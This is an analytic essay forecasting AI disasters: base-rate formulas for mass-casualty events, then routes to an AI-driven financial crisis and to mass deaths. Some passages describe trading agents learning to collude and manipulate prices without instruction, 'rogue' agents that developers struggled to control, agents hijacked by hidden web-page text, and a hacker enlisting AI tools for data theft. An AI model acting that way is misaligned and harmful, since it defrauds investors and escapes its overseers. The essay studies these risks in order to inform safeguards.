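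Only a small and uneven share of AI incidents is reported. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that journalists favor surprising or controversial cases, and that only a very small fraction of what they publish reaches the AI Incident Database, almost all of it in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that large companies get more coverage than small ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that relying on incident reports favors sudden and alarming events over harm that builds up slowly.

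Mengesha and colleagues give an example of how badly a count can mislead. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two for 2024 and, for 2025, 12 entries representing between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the 12 concerned individual people and three concerned safety tests, so nearly all of the increase must have come from the other three, which were composites. One of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so a single company disclosure can outweigh every individual case in the database.

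Severity ratings are also unreliable. In a pilot by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, two human reviewers independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Extending a curve fitted to these counts into the 2030s quickly gives absurd results. Trout and colleagues combined AI Incident Database entries with lawsuits, banned accounts and other company disclosures into one index, which roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. If it kept doubling each year, it would be over 16,000 times its 2025 level by 2039. Even from a correct forecast of the index, we could infer little about how many incidents would kill 50 people.

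Better methods try to remove the distortions first. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divides counts by estimates of exposure, corrects for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to detect surges of public attention. These corrections can improve estimates of the trend in common failures, but they can't make up for a lack of large ones.

### Turning a short record into a probability

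The simplest calculation for events with 50 or more deaths uses the two 737 MAX crashes. Two events in the 36 years from 1991 to 2026 give a rate of about 5.6% a year. If that rate is constant, the chance of at least one event in any decade is 1 − exp(−0.56), or about 43%.

This method treats the rate as known, although two events are not enough to measure it well. It also gives a probability of zero for any technology that has not yet had a disaster. A better formula for short records is

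**P = 1 − (n / (n + T))^(k + a)**

- ***n*** is the length of the record in years.
- ***k*** is the number of events in it.
- ***T*** is the length of the forecast period in years.
- ***a*** is the prior weight, which is the fraction of an event that the forecaster adds to the count before looking at the record.

The formula comes from averaging the chance of a disaster-free period, exp(−*rT*), over many possible values of the rate *r*, with more weight on rates that fit the record better. The weights follow a gamma distribution with mean (*k* + *a*)/*n*.

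The fraction *n*/(*n* + *T*) is the share of the total time, past and future, that the record covers. When the record is long, the fraction is close to 1 and the chance of a disaster is small. Each event in the record multiplies the chance of a disaster-free period by this fraction once more.

The choice of *a* matters most when there are no events. Statisticians often use 1/2, the Jeffreys prior, which is meant to have little influence on the answer. With 14 years and no events, *a* = 1/2 gives a 24% chance of at least one event in the next decade, while *a* = 1 gives 42%.

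Those 14 years are roughly the period since 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest and set off the current wave of machine learning. Machine-learning systems have had an event with 50 deaths in that time only if Minab counts. The table compares machine-learning systems with the broader reference class.

| What the forecaster counts | Events | Years | Constant rate | Formula with *a* = 1/2 |
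|---|---|---|---|---|
| All automation failures | 2 | 36 | 43% | 46% |
| The same, with the 737 MAX crashes as one event | 1 | 36 | 24% | 31% |
| The same, with two more air crashes from the 1990s | 4 | 36 | 67% | 67% |
| Machine learning, without Minab | 0 | 14 | 0% | 24% |
| Machine learning, with Minab | 1 | 14 | 51% | 55% |

Counting Minab more than doubles the machine-learning estimate, from 24% to 55%. Adding it to the broader class would raise that estimate less, from 46% to 58%, because that record is longer and already contains two crashes. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that Minab belongs in the machine-learning class can give the 55% estimate a weight of 30% and the 24% estimate a weight of 70%, which yields about 33%.

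The constant-rate method assumes that events occur independently, but the broader class includes the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened within five months of each other and resulted from the same design flaw. Counting them as one event cuts the estimate from 43% to 24%.

Looser counting raises the estimate. In 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people, and a jury held the maker of its flight-management system 17% responsible. Two years later, 225 people died in the crash of a Korean jet, which a radar system could have prevented if a software problem had not impaired it. eWeek lists both as software-related deaths, and including them brings the estimate to 67%. Software's role is even less clear in the case of a Lauda Air jet that broke up over Thailand in 1991, probably because a thrust reverser deployed in flight. Stanford University's *London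 Ambulance Disaster*, a page on computer failures, also discusses this accident. Boeing had initially claimed that software made such a deployment impossible.

Lists of financial failures have equally loose criteria. The AIGovOps Foundation's list, which links each case to AI risk standards, includes the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Both involved software, but the people responsible were committing fraud. A base rate taken from that list would mostly measure how often companies break the law.

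The starting date has less effect. Starting in 1985, the year of the first Therac-25 overdose, gives two events in 42 years and lowers the constant-rate estimate from 43% to 38%.

### When the rate changes

All these estimates assume that a disaster is as likely in a decade of the 2030s as it was in a past decade. That is hard to believe when AI use is growing so fast. By Trout and colleagues' index, use of advanced AI in 2025 was about 19 times its 2023 level.

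One remedy is to measure the record in units of use instead of years. Suppose the 2030s contain ten times as much use of machine learning as the whole period from 2012 to 2026, and the harm per use stays the same. Then *n* is 1, *T* is 10, and the estimate without Minab rises from 24% to 70%. If safeguards cut the harm per use by 80%, *T* falls to 2 and the estimate is 42%. With Minab included, the two estimates are 97% and 81%.

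Most of the recent growth in AI use, though, has come from people chatting with AI systems or writing code with them, which rarely puts 50 lives at risk at once. The risk of mass casualties depends mainly on AI use in aircraft, hospitals, power grids and weapons. That use may be growing much more slowly, and nobody publishes a good measure of it.

A second method lets the yearly rate grow by a steady percentage. If the rate is *r*₀ now and grows exponentially at *g* per year, the expected number of events between *t*₁ and *t*₂ years from now is

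**M = r₀ × (exp(g × t₂) − exp(g × t₁)) / g**

and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−*M*). The growth rate *g* is approximately the growth in exposure minus the yearly decline in harm per use. For the 2030s, counted from January 2027, *t*₁ is 3 and *t*₂ is 13. Starting from the 5.6% rate for all automation failures gives these results:

| Net growth per year | Chance of at least one event in the 2030s |
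|---|---|
| −10% | 23% |
| −5% | 31% |
| 0% | 43% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 96% |

A difference of a few percentage points in *g* matters as much as the choice of reference class, but the evidence on *g* is poor. Trout and colleagues found that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. When they removed any one data source, the fall was still between 69% and 89%. They consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions, and some of the decline may come from users learning which tasks AI does well.

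Taken at face value, their figures show that each year AI use rose more than fourfold and harm per use fell by more than half, so the number of incidents still nearly doubled. Growth like that can't continue until 2039, because adoption will eventually level off. If harm per use kept falling after that, *g* would turn negative.

The history of cars suggests how slowly safety can improve in a mature technology. According to Trout and colleagues, the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, an improvement of about 2% a year. AI developers can update their systems much faster than drivers replace their cars, so 2% a year is probably too pessimistic for AI.

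Accidents lead to better safeguards, though often only after several of them. AECL blamed a faulty switch for the Ontario overdose, changed the switch and told its customers that the machine was safer, but four more overdoses followed. AECL finally fixed the problem in the 1987 recall by adding hardware protection against software errors. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash, and the FAA then required MCAS to use two sensors, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had "reacted to prior events too narrowly" and had not adequately considered their root causes.

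A first AI disaster in the 2030s would not necessarily make a second less likely straight away. The risk could stay high for months if investigators misidentify the cause or companies keep using the same system while they wait for the findings.

### Small incidents and large disasters

Small software failures are much more common than large ones, so forecasters may be tempted to estimate the rate of large failures from the rate of small ones. In *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News*, Ko, Dosono and Duriseti (2014) collected 386,381 English-language articles from 1980 to 2012 that contained the word "glitch", which they chose because "bug" usually referred to insects or illness. They grouped the articles into stories, read a sample, and found that about once a month the news reported that a software problem had caused a death or injury or threatened someone's food or shelter.

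At that rate, the whole period would have produced nearly 400 such stories. eWeek's list, which covers 1985 to 2003, contains only two events with 50 or more deaths. Mass-casualty events were therefore a very small share of the serious failures, and this estimate of their share is probably too high, because reporters are more likely to miss one injured patient than a crashed airliner.

The difficulty is that the ratio of large events to small ones depends on the shape of the tail, the part of the distribution that contains the rare, extreme losses. With a heavy tail, a few very large events account for much of the total. A common model is the power law, in which

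**yearly rate of events with at least x deaths = yearly rate of fatal events × x^(−α)**

The exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. When α is 1, events with at least ten deaths are a tenth as common as all fatal events. When α is 2, they are a hundredth as common.

Suppose AI systems cause 12 fatal incidents a year. The chance that at least one incident in a decade kills 50 or more people is then 91% if α is 1, 29% if α is 1.5 and 5% if α is 2. The number of small incidents is the same in all three cases. Estimating α requires some large events, which the record lacks, and collecting thousands more reports of minor failures would barely help.

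Fitting a power law also means assuming that small and large events follow the same pattern. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice and a control system that shuts down a regional power grid may have nothing in common except that both are called AI. In that case, the frequency of bad medical advice would not help estimate the risk of a blackout.

Trout and colleagues think that the worst losses from a single incident are growing. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company in Minnesota sued Google, saying false claims in AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Several families have also brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies. These cases are weak evidence for this view, because the worst case on record tends to get worse as the number of cases grows. Similarly, the largest flood in a century is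 usually bigger than the largest in a decade, even if the river has not changed.

Market concentration is a better reason to expect a heavy tail. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of the deployments that Trout and colleagues describe, so one defect could affect many customers at once. The CrowdStrike outage happened this way, and CIO Dive reports that it may have been the worst single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance. A count of earlier, ordinary computer crashes would have given insurers little idea of its size.

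Minor incidents are more useful as warnings about particular weaknesses. The software problems in the Therac-20 hurt nobody, but an engineer who had found them could have predicted what would happen in a machine without interlocks. A forecaster can look for similar cases today, in which an AI system made a dangerous error and a separate safeguard caught it, and then check whether companies plan to keep that safeguard.

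### Do AI agents have a fair reference class?

Base rates help forecasters correct estimates that their own reasoning has made too low or too high. AECL's analysts thought in detail about how their machine could fail and put the probability of a particular error at one in 100 billion. A crude estimate from the failures of other computer-controlled machines would almost certainly have been higher and closer to the truth. Base rates are also a useful check for a forecaster who has read a convincing story about AI crashing a power grid and now thinks it is bound to happen.

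The objection is that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are too different from a radiation machine or an order router. Trout and colleagues write that the length of the tasks agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, agents in January 2030 could complete tasks about 500 times as long as at the end of 2026. Trout and colleagues argue that past losses are a poor guide to a technology that changes this quickly.

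They also identify differences in kind. Ordinary business software has a limited purpose, while agents accept open-ended instructions. An attacker can hijack an agent with a few sentences hidden in a web page. Employees fall for tricks too, but they don't all acquire the same new weakness overnight, as every copy of a model can when its developer updates it.

The base rates above also leave out deliberate attacks. Trout and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. No system in the table of past failures gave an attacker anything like that ability. A forecast that covers misuse therefore needs an additional estimate that isn't based on counts of past accidents.

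These are good reasons to distrust any single number, but the record is still useful because much of what went wrong in the older cases had little to do with the technology. A company removed a safeguard to save money or trouble, nobody reviewed a change, or staff ignored a warning. Companies that deploy agents face the same temptations. Some differences between agents and older software may also reduce the danger, since an agent can check another agent's work and may notice an error that a fixed program would repeat millions of times.

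Base rates are best used as a starting range. The main estimates run from about 24% to 55% per decade, depending on the reference class and how Minab is treated. Someone who expects companies to put AI agents in charge of dangerous equipment quickly should start near or above the top of that range, and someone who expects slow adoption with strong safeguards should start lower. Either way, they can state which assumption changed their estimate and by how much.

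Trout and colleagues propose testing the agents themselves as another source of evidence. Insurers already use simulated break-ins to judge a company's computer security, and similar tests could measure how often an agent fails at the job it will actually do. Trout and colleagues call the results "quasi-actuarial" data. The data would be up to date, unlike a record that begins with the Therac-25, and testers could repeat the tests for every new model.

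Tests measure common failures much better than rare ones. If an agent completes 10,000 realistic test tasks without a dangerous error, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an agent performing a million such tasks a day would make 300 dangerous errors daily, and the number of people hurt would depend on the safeguards around the agent.

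## How AI could cause a financial crisis

Base rates give a starting range, but they don't show how a mistake at one firm could grow into billions in losses across the economy. AI could plausibly cause a financial crisis in four ways. Firms that rely on the same models could all sell at once, AI agents could drain a bank's deposits, trading agents could learn to manipulate prices, and attackers could use AI to disable banks or payment systems.

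Any of these could also do limited damage without causing a crisis. Prices soon recovered from the 2010 flash crash, and Knight Capital's error in 2012 cost mainly Knight. In a crisis, losses spread to firms that made no mistake, often because of leverage (borrowed money).

Suppose a fund buys $100 million of bonds with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of loans. If the bonds lose 5% of their value, they are worth $95 million, and the fund's own money has halved to $5 million. To get back to its original ten-to-one ratio of bonds to its own money, the fund must sell $45 million of bonds. Those sales push prices down further and may force other indebted funds to sell.

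Prices fall more steeply when liquidity, the ease of selling something without moving its price, is low. Liquidity tends to disappear in a panic because the firms that normally buy stop buying. Loss of trust can then do the most damage, because lenders who can't tell which borrowers are in trouble may stop lending to all of them, causing even sound firms to run out of cash.

A mild version of this happened in 2026, when hedge funds cutting their borrowing appear to have contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026). The trouble barely spread to other markets, and the Bank's explanation involves leverage and similar trading strategies, not AI.

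### An AI crisis and an AI bust

Many official warnings about AI and financial stability concern a different danger, that investors have paid too much for AI companies. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts the U.S. Federal Reserve surveyed named AI as a risk to the financial system. Their worries included cyberattacks, complicated AI financing, and disappointing AI earnings that could drag down the stock market. Only the first concerns what AI systems might do, so the 87% is not the share who expect AI to cause a crisis.

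An investment bust could be large. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Bank of England counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued in 2026. The Bank's November report describes the financing as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque". The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, sees a risk to financial stability if markets overvalue the returns, profits arrive late or the public loses trust in AI, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

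Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, has described how losses on AI investments could spread. If expectations about AI change, investment funds' AI holdings lose value, customers ask for their money back, and the funds have to sell assets. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his remarks, along with Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr's comparison of AI debt to the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Investors lost money on telecom networks even though the networks did nothing dangerous, and an AI bust could likewise happen even if every AI system worked as intended.

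The two kinds of crisis could also combine. Suppose disappointing profits would have cut share prices by 20%, but AI agents sold so quickly that prices fell by 28% instead. The agents would have added eight percentage points to the fall caused by the bust. A forecaster would need rules for deciding whether those eight points count, and an estimate of how much selling by agents can add.

### Firms that sell together

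Herding means that many market participants make the same trade at the same time. AI could cause it if agents built on the same few models interpret bad news in the same way. Their selling would make prices fall and become more volatile, and automatic risk limits would then trigger more selling.

Barr described this danger in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech he gave in Milan on November 16. He said that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond alike to new information, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt markets more broadly. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, had made a similar argument in June at a central bankers' forum in Sintra, Portugal. According to Constantin's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger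 market meltdowns* (2026), she was concerned that AI agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all reacting in the same way, even if none of them reacted irrationally.

A short formula shows why adding more agents doesn't solve the problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies trading agents built on large language models, considers the part of each agent's behavior that doesn't push prices back towards their true value. If that part has variance σ² for one agent, and the average correlation between agents is ρ, then the average over *N* agents has

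**variance = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²**

As the number of agents grows, the first term shrinks because individual mistakes cancel out, but the second term stays the same. If ρ is 0.5, a million agents have about half the variance of a single agent, the same as two independent traders.

Kohli (2026), an independent researcher, tested how such correlation would affect a market in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* by simulating AI agents that manage people's savings. The market contained 20 large American companies, with daily returns sampled from historical data from 1990 to 2022. Each client's agent used a model from one of several providers and revised its plan only when the client talked to it, which clients did more often after large market moves. Half of the agents also had a rule to reduce their holdings in volatile markets, and 30% had a rule to halve their holdings after a 15% loss. The agents'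 trades moved prices, which could set off more selling.

Kohli set the correlation between the agents' views using chatbot market shares, including one provider's 80.5% of worldwide use in September 2026, and earlier estimates of how closely different models agree. The average correlation was 0.49, so the agents' views were about as diverse as those of two independent investors. Dividing the market equally among a very large number of providers would raise the equivalent number of independent investors to only 3.5, because models from different companies also tend to agree.

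Kohli did not find worse crashes when one provider dominated. The agents' opinions mostly led them to sell one company's shares and buy another's, which kept the money in the market. Selling across the whole market came from the automatic risk rules, which made many agents reduce all their holdings at once.

Dependence on one provider did make the market fall further when that provider's model went wrong. Kohli gave some agents falsely pessimistic views for five days. The market fell by as much as 1.05% when the error affected the dominant provider, whose model about 80% of agents used, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. Kohli estimates that, overall, concentration amplified the effect of such an error about 5.7 times. Concentration made almost no difference if the error reached every provider, as false news in a shared data feed might.

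These results complicate Gary Gensler's proposed test of his own prediction, which was whether investigators would trace the crisis to one model or one data supplier. In Kohli's simulation, similar risk rules could cause a market-wide sell-off even when they ran on models from many companies.

The typical effects were too small to be a crisis. When agents held 5% of the market, their trading caused a fall of more than 1.41% in only one of every hundred five-day periods. When they held 15%, the one-in-a-hundred fall was 2.16%. Losses grew roughly with the square root of the agents' share, so quadrupling that share would nearly double them.

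The effects were much larger in some of the real crashes that Kohli replayed with agents added. With agents holding 10% of the market, the fall in early 2020 was 8.6 percentage points deeper than the actual fall of 39.7%. In a replay of the 2008 crisis, the agents made the fall slightly smaller, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. Such agents therefore seem most dangerous in a fast crash.

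Normal price swings in the early 2030s would reveal very little about what the agents would do in a panic. In a ten-year run, yearly volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market.

The agents in Kohli's simulation follow fixed rules and are not real language models. The simulation also leaves out borrowing, which often turns a fall in prices into a crisis, and bond and loan markets, where large sales usually move prices more. These two omissions probably make the danger look too small. The lack of bargain hunters, who would buy when the agents had pushed prices too low, may make it look too large. The percentages are therefore better evidence about which safeguards help than about how big a crash would be.

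This kind of selling has happened without AI. Kohli notes that before the crash of October 1987, investors had $60 billion to $90 billion in shares under "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling by formula as prices fell. In August 2007, computer-driven funds with similar holdings cut them at the same time. These cases show that investors who follow the same rules can end up selling together. A limited number of professional firms chose those rules, but an AI agent could bring similar ones to millions of households.

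### What could stop a joint sell-off

Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, the first market-wide halt comes after a 7% fall. A halt gives people time to check whether the news is real and lets buyers return. But it comes late, and a fund that must repay a loan that afternoon still needs cash while the market is closed.

Kohli also tested changes that would act earlier. The table shows how they affected the size of the agents' worst sell-offs when agents held 5% of the market.

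| Change | Effect on the worst sell-offs |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No measurable change |
| Much more personalized advice | 6% larger |
| Agents spread each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Agents limited to 10% of daily trading once they exceed 20% | 35% smaller |
| Clients' risk rules have different settings | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and it reduced the worst sell-offs by 59% to 70% across all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried. Requiring firms to use a wider range of AI models would not, on its own, have reduced market-wide selling, but it would have limited the harm from one faulty model.

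Central banks are running their own simulations. In April 2026 the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that it was testing for herding and rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank. They are considering whether markets need new circuit breakers or an emergency "kill switch" for AI trading, according to 信報財經新聞's Chinese-language report of Breeden's speech, *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). Project Logos, one of the Bank's projects with the BIS, puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market.

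By October the Bank was also considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). In a stress test, firms estimate how they would cope with a specified shock. A useful one would include how firms' agents react to each other's sales, because a firm that assumes it can sell at today's prices will probably report that it is safe.

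### Agents that drain a bank

A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash and uses the rest for loans and investments that it can't sell quickly at full price. If too many customers withdraw at once, even a healthy bank can run out of cash. Selling assets in a hurry may then cause losses large enough to make it insolvent, which gives the remaining customers good reason to withdraw their money too.

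Bank runs used to be slow because customers had to hear the news, decide what to do and move the money themselves. Phones and online banking have already made them faster. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day, about a quarter of its deposits, with no AI agents involved. Barr thinks agents could speed up withdrawals further by noticing a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and moving deposits automatically, which would leave banks and regulators less time to respond.

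Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and $15 billion in cash, and needs six hours to arrange a loan from the central bank. If customers withdraw 1% of the original deposits every hour, the cash lasts 15 hours and the loan arrives in time. If AI agents acting for those customers withdraw 1% every minute, the cash runs out in 15 minutes, even though the bank's loans and investments are just as sound.

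The agents' instructions would affect how far the run spread. Agents told to seek the highest interest rate would move deposits between banks, so the money would stay in the banking system and the banks that received it could lend to the one that lost it. Agents told to look for signs of failure could treat withdrawals from one bank as a warning about similar banks and start several runs at once, so false news could do as much damage as a real loss.

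The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, raised the same concern in November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) summarizes the committee's view that widespread autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each system did what its owner intended. Testing the systems one at a time would therefore not reveal this risk.

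Barr said that major banks had found AI agents trying to act in retail accounts when the bank could not verify their authority or confirm that the actions matched the customer's instructions. This is evidence that consumers' agents have started to reach banks. Banks have not yet seen a run caused by agents, and Barr's account doesn't show how much money they would move in a panic.

Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports two reasons to doubt that such runs will happen. Agents still face technical obstacles, and most depositors leave their money where it is even when they could earn more elsewhere. Agents could weaken the second reason by removing the effort that keeps people from switching, but it would still hold for the many customers who never give an agent access to their savings.

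Several defenses already exist. Deposit insurance gives most households little reason to withdraw their money from a failing bank, though it doesn't stop an agent from moving the money to earn a higher rate. A central bank can lend against a bank's good assets, and can lend much faster if the bank has prepared them in advance. Some financial companies have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. Barr wants agents to obtain explicit consent for particular actions and to have technical limits on what they can do, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026).

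A simple delay on large transfers by AI agents might help most. Even a few hours would give bank staff time to check the news and arrange a loan. But customers may fear being locked in, and introducing the delay during a panic could make the panic worse, so it would have to be a normal rule that customers already knew about.

### Agents that learn to collude

Human traders who fix prices usually have to communicate, which leaves evidence. AI agents might be able to collude without communicating. For example, two agents might make money by buying a share at $10.00 and selling it at $10.10. If one cuts its selling price to $10.05, it wins more customers, but the other soon matches it and both earn less. After many rounds of trial and error, each agent may learn that keeping the price at $10.10 is more profitable, even though nobody told them to cooperate and they never exchanged a message.

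Higher trading costs of this kind would be unfair to investors but would not cause a crisis. Manipulation of "positive-feedback investors", who buy because prices are rising and sell because they are falling, is more dangerous. Research by Wharton finance professors Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein shows how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to do this, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

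Suppose, for example, that several AI speculators know a share is worth $100. They buy together and push the price to $104. Other investors see the rise and buy too, which takes the price to $110, and the speculators sell to them. When the price starts to fall, those investors sell, perhaps driving it below $100. The speculators can then buy cheaply and start again.

Most of the money in this example moves from slow investors to fast ones, so the economy loses much less than the victims do. The losses could lead to a crisis if the victims had bought with borrowed money, because lenders would force them to sell as the price fell. They could also lead to one if other trading firms decided that the market was rigged and stopped buying. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee,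 has warned of collusion by AI agents and a threat to liquidity.

The slow investors might also rely on AI. Kohli cites research which found that language models' forecasts extrapolate from recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts do. Millions of savers who took advice from such models would be easier to manipulate than if they acted on their own varied opinions.

Dou and Goldstein's finding is about what AI speculators could do, not evidence that they have manipulated a real market. In real markets, competitors might also disrupt the scheme. If a share worth $100 is trading at $110, any firm with enough money can profit by betting that it will fall. Coordination is easiest where there are few traders and each can quickly see what the others are doing, so manipulation is more likely in small, specialized markets than in the market for shares in the largest companies.

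Human review would work less well here than against an obviously faulty program, because each trade might look reasonable by itself and a supervisor at one firm would see only half of the pattern. Regulators can compare trades across firms, but they may find no agreement to prosecute. Limiting how much one agent may hold and testing several firms' agents together in a simulated market would probably work better than reviewing each agent's decisions.

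Of the four routes, collusion seems the least likely to cause a crisis on its own. It could still leave a market fragile, with inflated prices and heavy borrowing, before another shock hit.

### An attack on banks or payments

A cyberattack could cause a crisis without any automated trading. The attacker would need to get into something that many institutions share, such as a widely used program or a cloud provider, and then stop payments or alter records of who owns what. Companies could then miss payrolls, and banks waiting for money might be unable to pay others. If nobody knew which balances were right, banks would be reluctant to lend to each other and customers would try to withdraw cash.

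In November the Bank of England reported that cyber and operational risks had risen significantly, partly because AI agents and freely downloadable models had become more sophisticated. It also cited recent incidents in which developers struggled to control agents. Barr's speech covered attackers who use AI and "rogue" agents that exploit weaknesses in the financial system without being told to. Vujčić pointed out that financial firms rely on a few technology suppliers, so one successful attack could reach many firms.

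A 2026 hacking campaign against South Korean financial companies gives some evidence of what one person can now do with AI. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that a hacker from China allegedly used tools based on Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The campaign reportedly breached two banks. According to the security company CrowdStrike, the hacker also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help find places to sell the data.

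The reported harm was data theft. Curi's account doesn't describe stopped payments, altered balances or customers rushing to withdraw their money. It also doesn't establish how much the AI tools contributed. Skilled hackers stole bank data before such tools existed, so this theft might have happened without AI.

The hacker in the South Korean case apparently wanted to sell stolen data. Someone with that aim has no reason to bring down the banks and may prefer to stay unnoticed. A government at war or a person who wanted to cause chaos would behave differently. For forecasting, the case is therefore better evidence of how easily one attacker can get in than of what a more destructive attacker could do afterwards.

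To disable a payment system, an attacker who had broken in would still have to reach the computers that process payments, defeat the backups, and keep staff from restoring the service. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update affected banks around the world but did not cause a financial crisis. Banks knew the cause within hours, and the update had not changed anyone's balance. An attack that corrupted records, including the backup copies, would be much harder to recover from.

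Central bank lending can supply cash to a sound bank that is waiting for delayed payments, but it can't establish which of the bank's records are correct. To do that, the bank needs copies that the attacker could not reach. It also needs people who know how to run essential services while the main system is down. AI could also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, but Vujčić noted that banks may face higher costs and other constraints when they use it this way.

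### How much finance AI agents control today

The strongest objection to the first three routes is that very few AI agents have the authority to cause a crisis. Barr said firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, and the Financial Policy Committee believes agents have only limited use in the most important financial functions.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England's fourth survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority, measured how much autonomy AI agents have in the sector. Business Quarter reports that, of those who completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% let agents take actions within set restrictions, 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

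These percentages count firms, not money, so they don't measure how much damage the agents could do. One large bank with a broadly autonomous agent could matter more than fifty small companies. Requiring a human decision is also a weak safeguard if people accept whatever the agent recommends. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions. If a frightening headline led many of them to ask the same chatbot whether to sell, they could all sell at once even though each person made the final decision.

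Human traders expect to keep their jobs for some time, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the danger of rogue agents is a good reason for it. A firm that could lose everything in an afternoon, as Knight nearly did, will hesitate to give an agent control of its money, and that caution can slow adoption and make an accident less likely.

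That protection may weaken as agents build a good record. A firm that sees a competitor profit from autonomous trading will feel pressure to copy it, and after several years without a serious loss, managers may decide that human checks are an unnecessary expense. The traders' phrase "a long way off" could also allow for widespread use by 2035, so their view is better evidence about 2027 than about most of the 2030s.

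The objection is much weaker against the fourth route, cyberattacks, because banks can decide how much authority to give their own agents but can't control the tools attackers use. A cyberattack is therefore probably the most likely way for AI to cause a billion-dollar financial loss early in the decade. A crisis driven by AI traders or deposit agents would become more plausible later, if financial firms and their customers had given AI much more control by then.

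## How AI could cause mass deaths

A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital or a power grid can cause deaths as well as financial losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP forecasters ranked such attacks and AI errors in infrastructure ahead of military systems, transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

Each route starts with an AI error or a malicious user, but several other things must also go wrong before 50 people die. The table lists these conditions and the weakest link, the condition that is hardest to meet today and therefore protects people most.

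| Route | What must happen before 50 people die | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Error in infrastructure | AI controls an essential service and makes a dangerous error; staff and automatic protection fail to stop it; the service stays down | An outage long enough to outlast the backups |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Someone is willing to cause deaths; they reach systems that keep people alive; staff can't restore or replace those systems in time | An attacker with both the skill and the wish to kill |
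| Military systems | Software proposes a wrong target or misreads an enemy; a commander accepts the advice; forces strike a crowded place | Human review |
| Transport | Many vehicles share a fault; something triggers it in all of them; they crash instead of stopping; nobody halts the fleet | Many dangerous failures at once |
| Biological misuse | Someone wants to kill many people; AI gives them help they lacked; they finish the physical work undetected; doctors can't contain the result | The physical work |

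### Errors in critical infrastructure

An AI error can black out a region only if the operator has given AI some control over the grid. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, expects serious incidents as operators connect powerful AI to critical infrastructure. It also cites poor documentation of the systems already in use. Engineers who don't know which parts of a control system rely on AI will take longer to find a fault.

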